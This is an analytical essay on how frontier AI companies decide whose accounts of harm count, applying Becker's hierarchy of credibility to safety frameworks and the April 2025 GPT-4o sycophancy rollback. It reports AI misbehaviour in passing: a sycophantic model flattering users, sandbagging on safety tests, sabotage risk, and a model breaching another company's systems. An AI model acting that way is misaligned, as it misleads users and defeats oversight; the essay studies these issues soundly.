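# Whose accounts of harm count in AI safety: Howard Becker's hierarchy of credibility and the frontier AI companies

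## Becker's argument and the ranks inside AI safety

Accounts of harm from AI systems come from people in very different positions. A chief executive may warn a parliament that future models could help terrorists. A biologist hired to test a company's model may report that it explained a dangerous laboratory procedure. A mother may write to the help desk that her son has hardly slept since he began talking to a chatbot every night. Each of these is an account of harm, which here means anyone's statement that an AI system has hurt someone or may do so.

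The companies that build these systems cannot act on all such accounts, so people inside them have to decide whom to believe. They decide partly on the evidence, and a controlled test is far better evidence on certain questions than a worried letter. But the speaker's position may also affect whom they believe, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much.

In *Whose Side Are We On?*, the American sociologist Howard S. Becker described a "hierarchy of credibility", in which people's right to be heard and believed depends on their rank. He wrote the essay as a presidential address to the Society for the Study of Social Problems, and the journal *Social Problems* published it in the winter of 1967. Becker was explaining why people accuse sociologists of bias, and he had hospitals, prisons and schools in mind. Applying the idea to AI companies extends it, and the extension may or may not hold.

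### How rank turns into credibility

Becker started from a suspicion among sociologists of his day that those who studied drug users or delinquents had grown too fond of them, and that this had biased their results. He thought people who studied deviance rarely hid embarrassing findings, so the worry was about which questions they asked. Too many would put the rule-breaker in the right and the respectable citizen in the wrong, and too few might show the opposite.

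Becker then put aside whether the charge was true and asked when people make it. But when we trace an argument to the interests of the person making it, he wrote, "we have still not proved it false" (quoted in Martyn Hammersley's *Which side was Becker on?*, 2001). Similarly, if somebody shows that an AI company ignored a complaint because of who sent it, the complaint could still be mistaken.

Becker argued that researchers tend to be accused of bias when they give credence to people at the bottom of a ranked relationship. He called those who run an institution superordinates and those subject to it subordinates. Warren and Garthwaite (2017), two British social scientists who used Becker's essay to think about who pays for university research, quote his examples of these pairs, which are police and drug addicts, teachers and pupils, and physicians and patients.

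Becker begins his explanation of why rank brings credibility with the flow of information. In any organisation, reports are supposed to travel upward, as from a prison guard to a supervisor to the warden. Members therefore take it for granted that the people at the top have the fullest picture, and that people lower down, who receive only pieces, have a partial and distorted one. On this view, a patient who says that a hospital treats people badly may be honest but is badly placed to know.

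Becker then added a moral element, which he took from an earlier American sociologist, William Graham Sumner. Sumner held that rank and status belong to a group's mores, the customs its members feel bound to keep. If so, a member in good standing may guess that the warden is better informed than the prisoner, but also feels obliged to believe the warden and disloyal for doubting him. Becker wrote, ironically, that "everyone knows" that "responsible professionals know more about things than laymen".

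In Becker's argument, people believe superordinates partly out of moral duty, not only because they think them better informed. If information were the only reason, a prisoner with good records could change people's minds by producing them. Where belief is also a duty, the records may not be enough, and anyone who takes them seriously comes under suspicion too.

Becker argues that rank determines how "credibility and the right to be heard" are distributed. A person can lack either one, because some people are heard but not believed and others are never heard. In the encyclopedia entry *hierarchy of credibility*, the "underdogs" may be completely discredited, and often they have no voice at all. The difference matters in practice at a company with hundreds of millions of users, where a complaint can fail simply because no employee reads it.

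Becker uses the example of a study of life in a mental hospital to show how the charge of bias arises. A sociologist who wants to understand the patients will ask what pressures the doctors and administrators put on them. Unless the sociologist also studies the doctors, the report will not explain why the doctors apply those pressures or give them a chance to show that the patients' complaints are unfounded. Officials will call such a report one-sided. Yet Becker observed that most medical sociologists saw hospitals as doctors do, and nobody complained about that. Similarly, researchers on youth asked why young people cause adults so much trouble, but hardly ever asked about the trouble adults cause them.

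Becker's argument is persuasive, but it rests on examples that readers are likely to recognise. He wrote that a review of representative cases would support him, but he did not conduct one, and he gave no count of how often researchers face the charge from either direction. The essay is useful for suggesting what to look for, but it offers little evidence of how common those things are.

The 1967 essay could leave the impression that the view from the top is mostly pretence. Much later, in *Making Sociology Relevant to Society*, Becker (2003) also refined the part about information, granting that people higher in a hierarchy do know some things, while others in the same situation know other things. Parents miss much of their children's lives, bosses miss much of what happens at work, and the police do not know everything about crime. This version is more useful and easier to defend, since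 it requires only that neither the subordinate nor the official can see everything, not that the subordinate is right and the official wrong.

### Why officials "usually have to lie"

The essay's best-known and harshest claim is that officials "usually have to lie". Becker admitted that this was a rough way to put it but stood by it. He blamed the position officials are in more than their character. Society entrusts them with hospitals, prisons and schools, gives them the authority to act when things go wrong, and holds them to account if they do nothing or if what they do fails. But Becker thought institutions rarely do what society wants of them. He wrote that hospitals do not cure people, prisons do not reform prisoners, and schools do not educate pupils.

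Taken literally, that is false, since hospitals cure many people. The argument needs only a lasting gap between what an institution promises and what it delivers, and a group of people who must answer for that gap. Those people will deny the failures they can and explain away the rest. An account from below is then a threat, whatever the speaker's intentions, because a patient or a prisoner has seen the gap at first hand and can show that the official line is wrong.

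Subordinates don't have the same reason to object when a study favours the officials. Becker imagined a report on a school that describes every pupil but one as a liar and a cheat. Each pupil can assume that he is the exception. No pupil is responsible for the pupils as a group, so none has a duty to defend them, and most will never hear of the report. Complaints of bias therefore come almost entirely from officials, even if studies slanted in their favour are at least as common as studies slanted against them.

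A story Becker told in 2003 suggests that lying is only one of the ways officials set aside an unwelcome account. He and his colleagues had spent several years studying a medical school, and at the end its physicians asked for recommendations. The sociologists asked them to name a problem first. The physicians said that students crammed for examinations and then forgot everything. They agreed that they would prefer students who could examine a patient, take a history, order tests, make a diagnosis and plan the treatment. The sociologists suggested that they stop the written examinations, give each student two patients, and check the results by examining the patients themselves. The physicians could see that this would probably work, but they turned it down because it would take too much time from their research, administrative duties and own patients. Becker concluded that people usually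 want a panacea, which he defined as something that removes what they dislike without upsetting any arrangement that suits them.

The people in charge in this story accepted the account of what was wrong but declined to pay to fix it. Nobody lied or doubted anyone's word. In an AI company, a manager who disbelieves a report that the product harms some users will leave the product as it is, and so will a manager who believes the report but finds the remedy too expensive. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell the two apart, though only the first is a case of the hierarchy of credibility.

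### When the ranking comes into dispute

Up to this point Becker was describing what he called the nonpolitical situation, in which the ranks are in tension but nobody has organised to change them. Patients complain about doctors, but they don't propose to write the prescriptions themselves, and no one suggests that addicts should make the rules for the police. Because nobody challenges the ranking, its effect goes unnoticed, and people who side with the officials do not feel that they have taken a side.

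In a political situation the subordinates have organised, and they have leaders who speak for them. The two groups now fight over the hierarchy of credibility too, since a group that disputes who should rule also disputes who has the right to say how things are. Becker's example was the 1965 uprising in Watts, a Black district of Los Angeles. Everyone understood that an account of it would have to include the residents' view as well as the police's. Both camps now accuse researchers of bias, usually for leaving out data that matter and seldom for presenting false data.

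Being believed is much of the power a subordinate group has, so the group loses power at once if people stop believing its spokesman. Superordinates can survive a loss of credibility more easily because they have other resources.

Becker warned in a footnote that no situation is permanently political or nonpolitical. Open revolt can make a nonpolitical situation political, and a political one can become nonpolitical again once everyone has accepted a new ranking. In Hammersley's summary, the ranking is largely uncontested in a nonpolitical situation, while in a political one there is no agreement on it. (He also rejects the common belief that Becker was urging researchers to take the underdog's side.) At an AI company, the same complaint might therefore be received differently in different years. A single user who says that a chatbot encouraged a delusion is in the position of Becker's mental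 patient, but a group of families with a lawyer and a spokesman is not.

### How AI companies look for harm

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defines frontier models in its report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* by what they can do. It sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so the companies at the frontier change over time.

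These companies learn about harm mostly through a few standard procedures. One is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers write a set of tasks or conversations, run the model through them and score the answers. One evaluation may measure whether a model could help a novice with a step towards a biological weapon. Another may measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Somebody has to think of a danger before anybody can test for it, so the people who choose the tests have a good deal of influence over what the company finds out.

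In red teaming, testers try to make a model behave harmfully so that the company can find faults before release. A successful attack produces an example, which proves that a failure is possible but doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

An A/B test gives some users a new version and compares their behaviour with that of the other users. If the company assigns users at random and the groups are large, the test provides strong evidence about whatever the company measures, such as how many people return the next day or how often they press the approval button. It provides no evidence about anything the company doesn't measure, so a user who returns every night counts as a success even if they are sleeping less.

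Companies also search records of real conversations, which they can use to produce a prevalence estimate, the share of users or conversations that show a given sign of harm. The estimate depends on which signs the company searches for, and it excludes harm that leaves no trace in the text.

The companies give their views on this in two kinds of document. A system card is the report on testing and known risks that a company publishes with a model. A safety framework states which dangers the company tracks and what it must do when a model reaches a set level of danger. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. The companies write both themselves, and most of what they promise in them is still voluntary.

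The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts from over 30 countries helped to prepare, describes the methods for measuring the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI as nascent. It finds evidence particularly sparse on how AI systems interact with social institutions, including schools and health care. A company has a decent reason to prefer official tests to anecdotes where the tests are well developed, but where they are weak, people who see the effects firsthand may hold much of the evidence that exists.

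Governments apply some outside pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office, but someone at the company must first recognise an event as a serious incident. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It defines an AI incident as one with consequences such as physical injury, disrupted infrastructure, infringement of rights and loss of property. These examples do not include slow changes in a person's mind or relationships, though the wording would not exclude them.

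### Who can give an account of harm

Anne Washington and Rachel Kuo applied Becker's argument to the AI industry's stated principles in *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?* (2020). They analysed 15 codes of ethics for data science and AI, five from corporations (including Google, Microsoft and IBM) and ten from professional associations. They placed companies, associations and governments among the superordinates, because they define what counts as benefit and harm, and placed users and community organisers among the subordinates. For comparison, they drew on interviews with 30 organisers and activists who campaigned on policing, imprisonment and immigration.

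They found that the codes tended to treat "society" and "customers" as the same thing. Separating them turns Becker's two ranks into three, since a paying customer has some standing with a company and a person who is merely affected by its product has none. Their example is COMPAS, a program that scores people under arrest for the risk they pose. Its customers were bodies such as the Wisconsin Department of Corrections. The people it scored had not chosen it, and a mistaken score could help put a low-risk person in prison. The extra rank is worth keeping despite the study's limits. An ethics code states ideals, these codes all predate today's chatbots, and a company may not follow its code when it handles a complaint.

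At least nine groups can give an account of harm about a frontier model. Their access and powers differ between companies, and the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Who | What they can see | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Summaries from every team, along with the legal and financial position; few conversations at first hand | Whether to release, delay or withdraw a model; budgets; the content of the safety framework |
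| Safety researchers | Evaluation and red-teaming results, often before release; some records of use | Which tests to write and what to report upward; they can usually advise a delay but not order one |
| Product teams | A/B tests, user ratings, patterns of use, summaries of complaints | How the product behaves by default; which changes to propose for release |
| Independent assessors | The models and records that the company opens to them, for an agreed period | Their own conclusions and, within the terms of access, what to publish |
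| Clinicians | A patient's condition over time, and what the patient tells them about the AI system | The patient's treatment; nothing in the product, unless the company asks for advice |
| Contract workers who rate answers or review conversations | Large numbers of single conversations, with little sign of what happened afterwards | The rating of each item, under the company's instructions |
| Users | Their own conversations and the effect on their own lives | Whether to complain and whether to stop |
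| Families | Changes in a user's sleep, mood, spending or behaviour; the conversations often only later | Whether to complain, sue or go to the press |
| People affected who never used the product | The damage itself, such as a faked image or a wrong decision; often not which system caused it | Very little, and they may not know whom to tell |

People at each lower rank have less power to decide, but their ability to see harm doesn't shrink in the same way. An executive can learn what share of conversations shows signs of distress without knowing what happened to any of those users. A user's sister or psychiatrist may know exactly what happened to that user but have no way to tell whether the case is one in a hundred or one in ten million. Becker described this pattern in 2003, in which each party knows something that the others do not.

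Clinicians are hard to place in the list because rank in one institution need not carry over to another. In Becker's hospital, the physician is the superordinate, whose word outweighs the patient's. When the same physician writes to an AI company about a patient, the company's staff hold the records and make the decisions, and the physician becomes an outside informant. Professional standing probably still counts for something, though a company may treat a doctor it has hired as an adviser quite differently from one who writes in unasked.

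Independent assessors, the outside bodies that a company allows to test its models or inspect its safety work, raise a different problem. Warren and Garthwaite worked on evaluations of British public services in which the body that commissioned the service also paid the university to judge it, and so had an interest in a good verdict. They argued that this arrangement made it possible to bend results, though they did not claim that anyone had, and that universities were putting their reputation for integrity at risk. An assessor who depends on an AI company for access faces a similar risk even if no money changes hands.

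The order of the middle rows is also uncertain. Safety researchers may have the authority on paper to delay a release that a product team wants, but an observer can tell which group ranks higher in practice only when the two disagree and somebody has to choose between them.

### Rank as a hypothesis

Becker's argument leads to a testable prediction about these groups, which is that when two accounts of harm rest on equally good evidence, the one from the higher-ranking person will do more to change a company's evaluations and safety framework. If this is right, a safety researcher who builds a test from users' complaints would have to defend its rigour, while a colleague who builds one from an executive's worry would not. Complaints would also carry more weight once an organised group backed them, even if the facts in them stayed the same.

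Perhaps the companies weigh accounts by the quality of the evidence rather than by rank, and people higher up have better evidence. Executives and researchers can draw on experiments and millions of conversations, while a user has only their own experience. Since rank and good data usually go together in these companies, the two explanations predict much the same thing most of the time, and a long list of ignored complaints would not show which is right.

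Cost is another possible explanation, as the medical school case suggests. A company might set aside any account that would be expensive to act on, whoever gave it. A senior safety researcher with excellent data would then fare about as badly as a user, and the hierarchy of credibility would explain little.

The informative cases are therefore a well-documented account from someone near the bottom of the hierarchy, a poorly documented one from someone near the top, or two accounts of similar quality and burden from people of different ranks.

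## Which harms a safety framework admits

When a company chooses which dangers its safety framework covers, it limits which accounts of harm it can later weigh against each other. If someone reports a harm outside those dangers, the framework gives staff no duty to act on the report, even if they believe all of it.

OpenAI has published unusually explicit rules for which harms its safety framework covers. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers only "severe harm", which the company defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it works on many smaller harms by other means, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

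### The five criteria

OpenAI gives a capability the status of a Tracked Category, and prepares safeguards against it in advance, if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a believable scenario in which the harm reaches the scale given above.
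- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel its harms immediately, or no feasible remedy exists.

Three capabilities met OpenAI's criteria in April 2025: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new route to severe harm and needs safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, approves the threat models and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee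 oversees the decisions.

Including a harm on this list can place a heavy burden on the company. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Another of its models had also breached the systems of Hugging Face, a separate AI company. OpenAI responded to both events by pausing part of its training for two weeks, holding back its largest planned run, and adding monitoring that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

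OpenAI's Research Categories sit below its Tracked Categories and cover capabilities that fail at least one of the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to study these capabilities and develop tests for them. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, and sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use.

### How persuasion left the list

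Until April 2025 OpenAI also tested its models for persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would stop assessing before release whether a model could manipulate people, for example to help swing an election. OpenAI said that many of these risks need solutions at the level of society, and that they "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which criterion they failed. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would replace the tests with the Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

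Goldman and Kahn quoted an anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI who found this reasonable. He argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer and more ambivalent danger than a weapon. The point about ambivalence is a good one. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories, so a tester cannot tell from a high persuasiveness score whether the effect on users will be good or bad.

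Difficulty of measurement can't be the whole explanation, though. In the same revision, OpenAI took nuclear weapons off the tracked list, partly because nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting. It made them a Research Category but did not do this for persuasion. Either the company thought persuasion could not cause severe harm as it defines the term, or it thought other tools would handle the problem better. Its published reasons are closer to the second explanation.

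### A complaint about delusions, taken through the criteria

Suppose 800 users or relatives write to OpenAI within a few months to report that ChatGPT agreed with a growing delusion and made it worse, and 60 of the letters mention a hospital stay. The published wording of the criteria allows a fairly definite answer about whether the framework covers this harm, though OpenAI's staff might read it differently.

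The criteria apply to capabilities, and the families are unlikely to write in those terms. Their letters will go no further under the framework unless an employee turns them into a claim about the model, for example that it can strengthen a false belief over weeks of conversation.

The letters do well on plausibility because they describe the path from the chatbot's replies to the injury, often in more detail than a threat model written in advance could. They are weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the illness, since some of these people might have fallen ill anyway.

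Measurability is less certain. Testers can write conversations in which a simulated user grows increasingly deluded, and score how often the model goes along with the delusions. It is much harder to show that the score tracks real injuries, which develop over weeks, and deliberately exposing volunteers to that harm would be unethical. But influence on people can be measured to some extent. Google DeepMind told Axios that it had developed evaluations of manipulation with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

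Whether the harm is severe depends on how many people it affected, which can't be determined from the letters. OpenAI's definition does not require the victims to suffer in one event or within a set time, so harm spread thinly over many people can meet it in principle. Sixty letters about hospital stays would represent 3,000 cases, enough to count as "thousands", if one affected family in fifty writes to the company, but only 120 if half of them do. Someone would also have to decide whether a psychotic episode is a grave injury. With 500 million users, 3,000 cases would be six in a million, far too rare for a test of a few thousand conversations to estimate reliably. The company could search its usage records for more cases, but it would need a reason to do so.

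It is debatable whether the harm is net new. People had delusions long before chatbots, and in 2021 they could already find others online who shared them. But OpenAI's wording takes scale and cost into account, and in 2021 nobody could offer hundreds of millions of people a patient listener at any hour for little or no money. A generous reader would accept that the complaint meets the criterion, but a strict one might reject it, particularly because the criterion also refers to a "threat actor" and no one here is attacking anyone.

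The complaint most clearly fails the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. A delusion grows slowly, doctors can often treat it, and OpenAI can change or withdraw the model. Although a death is irremediable for the person who dies, the criterion concerns the outcome as a whole, and OpenAI could in principle act after the first cases and prevent most of the rest.

This is a sensible reason to keep slow harms off a list of emergencies, but it depends on someone noticing the first cases. A company can correct a harm afterwards only if complaints reach an employee who can order a correction. OpenAI's criterion therefore relies on the complaint system to catch slow harms.

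The framework also leaves a gap because it covers only new models and updates that have a plausible chance of crossing a capability threshold. Further training can make a chatbot more flattering, as an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o did that same month, without bringing it closer to a threshold. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the revision overall but wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given further training).

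### Whether the criteria favour rank

The biological weapons category entered the framework without any victims. Experts described how a model might help a novice make a known pathogen, and OpenAI built tests around the steps. Eight hundred letters about something that has already happened would probably not have the same result. Becker's argument would lead us to expect a difference like this, and OpenAI's sources for choosing which dangers to cover also fit his argument. The company starts from its own research and signals and, where appropriate, adds feedback from academics, independent experts in the field, industry bodies and the US government, along with legal and policy mandates. It does not mention users or their families. A footnote does call past deployments an important source of information, but about existing risks.

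Yet none of the five criteria refers to the speaker. A professor of psychiatry who warned of slow psychological harm would face the same obstacle as a patient's sister. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list, even though people with standing in the company had once thought it belonged there. The criteria seem to sort mainly by the kind of harm. They favour sudden, testable dangers that have not happened yet, and the people who can describe those are usually experts.

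Rank may matter more in how strictly the staff apply the wording. OpenAI described the possible consequences of rapid self-improvement as "hard-to-predict" but still made it a Tracked Category. The potential stakes may well justify that. But the staff could have excluded self-improvement by insisting on a clear causal path to thousands of deaths, and they could include delusions involving chatbots by applying the wording just as flexibly to them. OpenAI has not published the discussions behind these choices, so outsiders can't tell whose argument was treated flexibly, or why.

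### Which OpenAI rules apply in December 2026

OpenAI has published a good deal about safety since April 2025, and it isn't obvious which document governs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates to 2023. OpenAI itself said that day that it "will evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* judged Astra to be Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

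OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It describes the safeguards the company uses in research, in internal use and after public release, and does not appear to be a new version of the framework. Version 2, with its five criteria, therefore still seems to be in force in December 2026.

But the November document does matter for complaints. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on it, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for users connected with cyberattacks, biological weapons, the illicit copying of models, or misbehaviour by the model. Any employee can nominate an incident for public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. As the report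 describes it, the reviewers do not look for users harmed by ordinary conversation, and those users cannot nominate an incident.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The document adds to the Preparedness Framework rather than replacing it, since OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework also covers manipulation again, though in a weak form.

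### How the other companies draw the line

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their frameworks more recently than OpenAI has. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April.

| Framework | Harm it covers | Manipulation | Grounds for identifying a danger |
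|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Outside the framework since April 2025 | Company research and signals; where appropriate, outside experts, industry bodies and the US government |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident | A listed risk without risk tiers | Much the same, with the European Commission and other agencies added |
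| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | No threshold of its own | What the company learns about capabilities and risks |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Severe harm; for manipulation, harm on a large scale | A misuse category with its own critical level | Internal lists of risks, internal expertise and relevant external research |

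Anthropic sets the highest bar for admitting a harm. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research. Anthropic discusses manipulation in connection with sabotage, where evidence that a model does not tend to deceive or manipulate users can support the argument that it is safe. The 800 letters might be evidence there of a model's tendencies, but Anthropic's concern at that point is a later global catastrophe, and the users' own injuries would not count towards it.

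Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to covering the harms described in the letters. The company added harmful manipulation to it in September 2025, explaining in its post on the update that it wanted to address risks in proportion to their severity (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model that reaches the critical level needs adequate safeguards before public release, so manipulation can stop a launch. But Google treats manipulation as misuse, which it defines as a threat actor using a model's capabilities to cause harm. That definition covers a propagandist who runs a thousand accounts but not a chatbot that agrees with a frightened man, because nobody is misusing the chatbot.

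Google also says it tries to learn from monitoring after release, including from incidents "relating to our frontier safety risk domains", so its existing list of domains shapes what it learns from use. Reports of real harm have some influence once a model has reached a critical misuse level, because Google then considers how often related events have happened and how bad they were.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists support tickets, reporting forms and the press among the ways the company may detect a safety incident, and the company may use investigations of serious incidents when it analyses risks. A user's letter could therefore enter the process, but the route is narrow. The framework sets out tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but for manipulation OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before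 it. The figure of 50 deaths from a single incident is also a poor fit for harm spread across many users, since 50 suicides after 50 separate conversations look like 50 incidents. A lawyer could argue that one faulty release was the single incident, and the broader words "severe harm" leave some room for that.

### The case for a short list

Critics objected when OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision "ignores context", since persuasion could be existentially dangerous to individuals such as children. Her objection concerns how OpenAI measures harm. The company adds up deaths and dollars across the world, so something that destroys one person's life hardly registers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their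 systems were getting closer to it.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, but offered no evidence that it was. The Astra pause, more than a year later, does not show why OpenAI acted as it did in 2025, but it suggests that the company will accept large costs because of a danger it has chosen to track.

A framework's defenders can reply to these criticisms that it is meant to leave some harms out. A company has to base its rule about engineered pandemics on experts' scenarios, because no one will have experienced one until it is too late. Attention is also limited. If 40 kinds of harm could each stop a release, managers would soon get used to granting exceptions, and might grant one for the pandemic risk. Anthropic makes a version of this argument when it writes that it wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic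 risks it prioritises most.

This argument seems right, but it is reassuring only if something else deals with the harms that the list excludes. All three companies say that something does. OpenAI points to its Model Spec, usage rules, misuse investigations and continuing research on emotional well-being. Anthropic names its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google refers to its wider responsibility and safety practices.

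Most of these tools can't help the 800 letter-writers as a Tracked Category would. A usage policy binds the customer, so the company can close a propagandist's account. But a deluded user has broken no rule, and closing their account would treat the injured person as the offender. Investigations of misuse start after release and look for wrongdoers. Research may persuade managers to change a product, but they can ignore it.

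The Model Spec is the most promising of them, because it governs how the model behaves. OpenAI could test a new model against it and refuse to release one that fed delusions. The November safety review might allow that, and Google notes that considerations outside its framework may lead to stricter safeguards. Managers at any of these companies can delay a launch for any reason. For tracked dangers, however, OpenAI has publicly promised not to deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards, and its published account of the Preparedness Framework contains no comparable promise about the Model Spec. An employee who wants to delay a launch because of the letters therefore can't cite a rule, as they could for a pathogen, and has to persuade managers to move the date.

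The companies could also put slow harms in a lower tier of their frameworks, rather than either making them a Tracked Category or leaving them out. Google introduced something similar in April 2026 with its Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks below the critical level and call for proportionate safeguards. So far it has set them for weapons and for risks from automated research and misaligned models, but not for manipulation. OpenAI could make harm from long conversations a Research Category, which would commit it to developing a threat model and tests, and to sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. The framework would then take the letters into account, though they still could not delay or stop a launch.

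## How evidence is ranked before a release

Most chatbot updates fall well short of the thresholds in a safety framework. Staff decide whether to release them through a product review, in which they weigh test scores, colleagues' impressions and the behaviour of a small group of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the most detailed public descriptions of such a review. The company published it on 2 May, days after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

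The ranking of evidence begins during training. To update a model, engineers first show it examples of good answers. They then have it write replies to many prompts, score the replies with several "reward signals", and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The engineers give each signal a weight, which determines how much users' approval counts relative to the other signals.

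### The four checks

The finished candidate then goes through four kinds of check:

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Power over a launch in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions and conversations on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Scores, which OpenAI treats as a proxy for usefulness | Weak candidates dropped out early |
| Hands-on checks by staff experts, or "vibe checks" | Long, free conversations with the new model | Opinions about how it behaves | No formal power, though managers could act on the opinions |
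| Safety evaluations | Mostly requests that a malicious user might make, plus questions about suicide and health | A judgement on whether the model meets the company's safety bar | Could block the launch |
| A/B tests | A small number of real users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, patterns of use | No formal power, but great influence |

For models that may be at the frontier, the safety evaluations also include red teaming and tests for the dangers in the Preparedness Framework.

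OpenAI used the word "blocking" only for the safety evaluations, which mostly covered cases where the danger came from the user, such as someone asking for help with a weapon. They largely left out cases where the model encouraged an ordinary user's reckless plan. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a launch. It had no test for sycophancy at this stage, although its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance.

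OpenAI's account does not mention anyone reading what users have written to the company about earlier versions. A complaint could affect the review only if an employee had already turned it into a test or a reward signal.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when engineers tested them separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

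Ratings of this kind can encourage sycophancy. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, quotes the AI researcher John Schulman as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. For example, someone who describes their business plan to a chatbot is a poor judge of whether it was right to praise the plan.

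The account of what happened next comes partly from OpenAI and partly from the *New York Times*, whose reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many candidate versions and put the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores into A/B tests. Staff called the winner HH. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

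The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off. Three employees told the reporters that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder version, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some experts said the model "felt" slightly off. The difference matters because managers can more easily overrule vague unease than a named fault. Both versions could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the people making the decision.

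OpenAI says they decided to launch because of the positive signals from users who had tried the model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. When one asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

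That version, known as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the worst version but left hundreds of millions of people with one that Altman had also called too sycophantic.

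By April 2025, the share of users who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that hiring an audience measurement firm in early 2023 was "controversial at the time" because researchers did not see why it mattered whether people used the product. A spokeswoman defended the measure on the ground that people return to things they find useful, but people also return to things they use compulsively.

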